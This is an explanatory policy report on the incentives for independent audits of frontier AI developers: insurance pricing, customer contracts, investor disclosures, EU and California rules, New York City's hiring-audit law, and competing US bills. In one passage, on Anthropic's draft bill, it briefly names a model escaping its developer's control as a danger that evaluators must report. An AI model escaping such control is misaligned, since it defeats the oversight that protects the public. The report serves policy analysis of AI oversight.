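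METR also became more critical as its access grew. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from elsewhere, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The harsh review didn't end the relationship, and Anthropic gave METR more access five months later.

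This is the experience of one evaluator with one unusually willing company. A similar series of pilots at OpenAI produced less, so pilots probably lead to deeper audits only where the company wants deeper audits or someone else insists on them. Auditors can make a low standard harder to defend by stating the assurance level of each pilot and limiting concessions to a single round. METR let companies leave its first Frontier Risk Report silently, partly because it depends on good working relationships with them. It will still depend on them in a second round, but companies that took part in the first will know what to expect, so METR may find it easier to stop allowing silent exits.

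## Ways to make audits worth buying: insurers, customers, investors and law

A pilot can show that an audit is feasible, but a developer has little commercial reason to repeat it unless someone else cares about the result. An insurer could charge an audited company less, a hospital could refuse to buy from an unaudited one, and investors could pay more for an audited company's stock. A government could also require the audit. As of early December 2026, most of these rewards were still proposals or predictions.

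| Source of demand | What existed by early December 2026 | What people had proposed or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Small specialist policies, often priced after tests of the product; optional AI exclusions in ordinary policies | Policies worth billions, with safeguards as a condition of cover |
| Business customers | Certificates for some AI agents | Contracts that require safety testing or an audit |
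| Governments as buyers | No general requirement for frontier audits | Audits before purchases for health and defence |
| Investors | Risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus | A higher share price for audited companies |
| Law | An EU code with exceptions; disclosure rules in California; bias audits in New York City | Yearly audits of large US developers; licensed verifiers whose clients gain some protection from lawsuits |

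### What an insurer could offer

An insurance premium has to cover the expected payout, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 4% chance each year of a claim that uses up its whole policy, and that a clean audit would lower this estimate to 3%. On a policy that pays up to $50 million, the expected payout falls from $2 million to $1.5 million. If the insurer passed on that $500,000 saving, it would roughly pay for an AAL-1 audit, but not for an AAL-2 audit, which costs about $1 million. On a $5 billion policy, the same audit would lower the expected payout by $50 million a year.

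Nobody sells AI policies worth billions of dollars. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times in autumn 2026, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In February, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a joint policy that offers AI liability limits of $25 million or more per organisation and is supported by certification of the customer's model.

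Insurers often simulate how a system behaves before they set a price, which the Hindustan Times story calls a de facto audit. This audit is narrow because the insurer wants to know how often a product will make costly errors. The insurer also has no obligation to tell the public what it finds.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, combines a standard, testing and insurance. Its standard, AIUC-1, sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, data protection and reliability. A business whose agent passes gets a certificate to show its customers, and the test results help an insurer price the risk. Underwriters Laboratories did something similar for electrical goods.

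AIUC-1 mainly covers products that businesses deploy. A customer-service agent could pass even if the developer of its underlying model had never let outsiders check how it decides whether to release a model. The certificate therefore creates some demand for testing, but much less for audits of frontier developers.

### Why rare, very large losses are hard to price

Insurers can cope with many separate accidents because the total is predictable. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI error. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the errors are unrelated, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all 1,000 use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs fifty times as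 much money available.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral. The newsletter argues that they can't price a failure that produces thousands of claims at once, which Kalinich called "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". It considers such a failure plausible because so many businesses rely on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

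Insurers also lack past losses from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. AIUC estimates that one could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Five years without such a catastrophe would be statistically compatible with a yearly chance anywhere from almost zero to 45%, so the expected payout could be anywhere from almost nothing to $45 billion a year. Boiler insurers, by contrast, had dozens of explosions a year to learn from.

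Audits won't quickly solve insurers' difficulty in pricing AI risk, because nobody has the claims records to show how much less often audited developers cause large losses. Any discount for being audited would depend on the insurer's judgement of the auditor, which would again put new auditors at a disadvantage.

The warnings about uninsured AI risk also come from interested parties. AIUC wrote its study with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry consider such warnings a campaign to sell new policies.

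### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most AI risk that insurers carry comes from ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Aon puts this "silent" share at more than 90%. A hospital with silent cover has less reason to ask whether a chatbot's developer has had an audit, because its insurer may pay for the chatbot's mistakes anyway.

Insurance cover for AI losses is starting to shrink. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In April, Jones Day advised policyholders in *"A-Eye" On Coverage*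 (2026) that many AI losses still fell under traditional policies.

Insurance exclusions for AI could increase demand for audits. A hospital whose insurer stops covering AI has to accept the risk, buy a specialist policy or choose a safer product, and an audit could help with any of these. Brundage and colleagues make this argument and want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly. They expect insurance to help mainly with the ordinary risks of using AI, and much less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

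But excluding AI from a policy also removes the insurer as a judge of audits, and the insurer may be better able to judge them than the hospital. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and create more disputes, and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

David Sacks suggested that insurance could also help enforce the White House Accord. If a company's internal checks under the Accord reported a safety problem, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. Directors would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to prefer that nobody recorded it. Fear of such records already makes some company lawyers wary of audits.

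### What customers ask for

A customer can require an audit in its contract with a developer. To be useful, the clause would have to specify the level of assurance and whether the audit covered the model the customer is buying, and give the customer a right to see at least a summary. It would also have to deal with updates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change, so a contract could require the developer to notify the customer when a finding lapses.

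*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) advises businesses to discuss safety testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers because these subjects are likely to shape future contracts. This is a forecast by a law firm that advises on such contracts, and it doesn't show that buyers are already refusing unaudited models.

Sales figures suggest that many buyers care more about price and novelty. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. One leading Chinese open model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, so some customers were willing to pay more, but the figures don't show whether audits were a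 reason. Developers on Vercel may also be less cautious than hospitals or banks.

The same report says that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter. A customer that insisted on an audit lasting several months might have to buy a model that most other customers were about to stop using. Business customers may therefore prefer audits of the whole developer, which can remain partly valid when the model changes.

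Governments are large customers too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require a specified level of audit, by accredited auditors, before buying frontier AI for uses such as health and defence. They also want public contracts to require developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. They see purchasing rules as a middle course between doing nothing and requiring audits of the whole industry.

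Such a rule would change a developer's payoff whatever its rivals did, so it could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. It would have less effect on developers that sell little to governments, such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products. If no supplier met its standard, a government would have to wait or waive the rule. Announcing the requirement a year or two ahead would give developers time to comply and auditors time to hire.

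By late 2026, the US government had not rewarded openness to auditors in its purchasing. Anthropic had submitted to more published outside review than most of its rivals, yet the Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer can't count on an audit to win public contracts if political disputes matter more.

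### What Anthropic told its investors

In principle, investors have a strong interest in audits. If an audit cut the chance of an accident that destroyed a trillion-dollar company by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving would be $1 billion, or about a thousand times the cost of an AAL-2 audit. But investors can't measure such a small change in risk. They can see when a product is delayed, and Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion a month.

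Anthropic described this trade-off to investors in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. Nearly a third of the document's 335 pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One is that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic also warned that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals that take fewer precautions. This is the disadvantage of going first that the models of waiting describe.

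On audits, Anthropic's prospectus matches what the company had already promised. According to thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic would go ahead with embedded evaluators but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. American securities law makes a company liable for materially misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic has to describe its arrangements accurately, but describing them doesn't oblige it to keep them for ever.

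Investors may have little power to insist on more. According to the newsletter's calculations, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it was not short of money. The founders also hold a special share that lets them largely control the company.

Press coverage of the offering gives no sign that the company's embedded evaluators raised the share price. Its valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion, and Yeni Şafak links investors' doubts to slower growth and price competition. The evaluators might have prevented a larger fall, but one company's valuation isn't enough to tell. A better test would compare how investors value several developers before and after each announces an audit, though OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027.

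### What Europe and California require

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests.

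A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint any, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a company from the commitment.

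OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August 2026. But the code commits signatories to evaluations of models, which can be much narrower than an audit of the company.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, among other duties described in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. Developers must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but they can comply by saying that none did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

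These disclosures could still help audits spread by making a missing audit easier for customers to notice. But buyers who already ignore a company's silence about audits might also ignore a sentence about them in a long report.

### How New York City required audits and got few

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the first law requiring independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must have the software audited every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers about five months later. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

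The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only software that replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, and each employer decides whether its own software does so. Two employers can use the same program and have different duties, because one gives the program's score more weight than any other factor and the other says it doesn't. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, considers it outside the law, is still looking for an auditor or has hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

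The law gave employers several reasons to stay silent. The highest fine was $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit could supply evidence for one. Job seekers couldn't sue under the law itself, and the city relied on complaints from people who had little way of knowing that an employer was using the software.

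The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors compare how often the software selects each group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. The software may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

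The law also left much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Many employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can inspect the supplier's data and code.

More reports did appear, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44, covering 116 audits. But enforcement remained weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller found that 75% of test calls about hiring software never reached the responsible city department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same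 audits. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

A law for frontier developers could avoid some of these faults. There are only a few such companies, and a threshold based on computing power is harder to dispute than the word "substantially". But Congress would still have to decide what auditors may see and who checks their work.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would require yearly independent audits. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to a summary from Trahan's office (2026), large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the audit would check their compliance. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their first audits would begin within a year of the law's passage,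 or 90 days after a newer company became large enough, according to PolicyRisk.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. Technology companies want a single national rule, so some might accept audits in exchange for it. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary that would keep stricter state laws in force. This makes the bargain less attractive. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

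Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked to Politico in October, would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess each large developer and its models. If they found an imminent danger of a specified kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

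| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit | Regular evaluations by registered evaluators |
| Rules the government could add later | Broad powers | Almost none |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | Stronger emergency power | Only through a federal court |
| State laws | Stricter ones survive, under the November revision | Overrides some, including rules on outside evaluation |
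| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced; revised text awaited | Private draft |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than FRONTIER on the government's powers but better on auditors' access to information, and noted that it would employ auditors on a continuing basis. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of Brundage's co-authors, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Both comments appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator on a fixed fee still has a reason to please a client that can hire someone else next time, which is why the Gujarat experiment also assigned auditors at random.

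The leak came a day after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR's embedded team. A law requiring continuing evaluators would hold Anthropic's rivals to something close to that arrangement, reducing the disadvantage of having gone first. OpenAI also endorsed mandatory independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Such support from companies that have not fully opened up on their own fits the models of waiting, because a law binds their competitors too.

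Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain because a Republican will still be president. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry.

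### Licensed verifiers and protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would reward developers for choosing an audit. In the plan promoted by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. A developer that opts in and is certified gets partial protection from certain lawsuits. A verifier can lose its licence if its clients fail to achieve the outcomes. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described a similar system in 2023, but their private regulators could also penalise a developer while keeping it as a client.

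Fathom (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods. It welcomed the FRONTIER Act for licensing such verifiers, though the Act would make audits compulsory for large developers.

Scholl thinks competition would push verifiers in the opposite direction. A developer wants a certificate quickly and cheaply, so a verifier that did more than the government's minimum would lose business. Customers might not object, because much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on other people. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition for clients that is supposed to drive better methods.

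Suppose a certificate saves a developer $100 million a year in expected legal costs. The developer will gladly pay $1 million for an audit, so the scheme creates demand for audits. But the certificate is worth the same $100 million whether the verifier was strict or lenient, and a lenient verifier charges less and is less likely to refuse, so legal protection alone gives the developer no reason to pay for a good audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against this outcome, in which companies get broad protection in return for shallow audits. They think the case for protection is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even the best safeguards could not have stopped.

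Fathom would deal with lenient verifiers by letting the government revoke their licences when their work fails in practice. That would work for faults that show up often, such as safeguards that hackers break within weeks, but it would work badly for catastrophic risks. A lenient verifier could certify developers for years before a catastrophe happened, much as credit-rating agencies overrated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

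Competition and random assignment may be easier to combine than Scholl suggests. A regulator could assign audits itself, have a second verifier repeat some of them, and give more work to the verifiers whose findings were confirmed. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator instead of the developer. This would need more qualified people than the field has now, and it would depend heavily on how well the government judges the verifiers' work.

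Any such market takes time to set up. The advocacy group ARI objected that FRONTIER's verifiers would need years to get going, while the bill would override state laws immediately. Trahan's November revision addresses part of this objection by letting stricter state laws survive, but it doesn't shorten the wait for verifiers.

### Whether a coming law speeds up voluntary audits

A developer that expects a law may start early to practise, as Anthropic said it was doing with its 2025 sabotage report. It may also hope to influence the rules or persuade legislators that none are needed. Several companies published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Yet a developer could just as reasonably wait, since it doesn't know which auditors will get licences, what standard they will use or whether this year's audit will count.

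Which of these effects is stronger depends largely on how much of the early work a company can reuse. Suppose an audit costs 10 and brings a benefit of 4 this year, and a law may require an audit next year. An early audit would then reduce the cost of next year's. It pays if the chance of the law, multiplied by that saving, is more than this year's net cost of 6. If the law is 80% likely and the saving is 8, the product is 6.4 and the company should go ahead. If the saving is only 5, the company should wait even if the law is certain.

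By this reasoning, AI companies in the United States had reason to wait in late 2026, because the FRONTIER Act's new text was unpublished and no licensed verifiers existed. Anthropic and OpenAI still brought in evaluators that autumn, but public anger and the White House had given them other reasons to do so. The effect of a possible law can't be separated from those pressures.

The calculation leaves out the harm that waiting does to the public. Nat Purser of AVERI, which wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Congress could give developers less reason to wait, without passing the law sooner, if the bill stated that an audit completed before it took effect would count towards the first year's requirement, as long as the audit reached a specified depth. Developers would then know that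 their early work would not be wasted.
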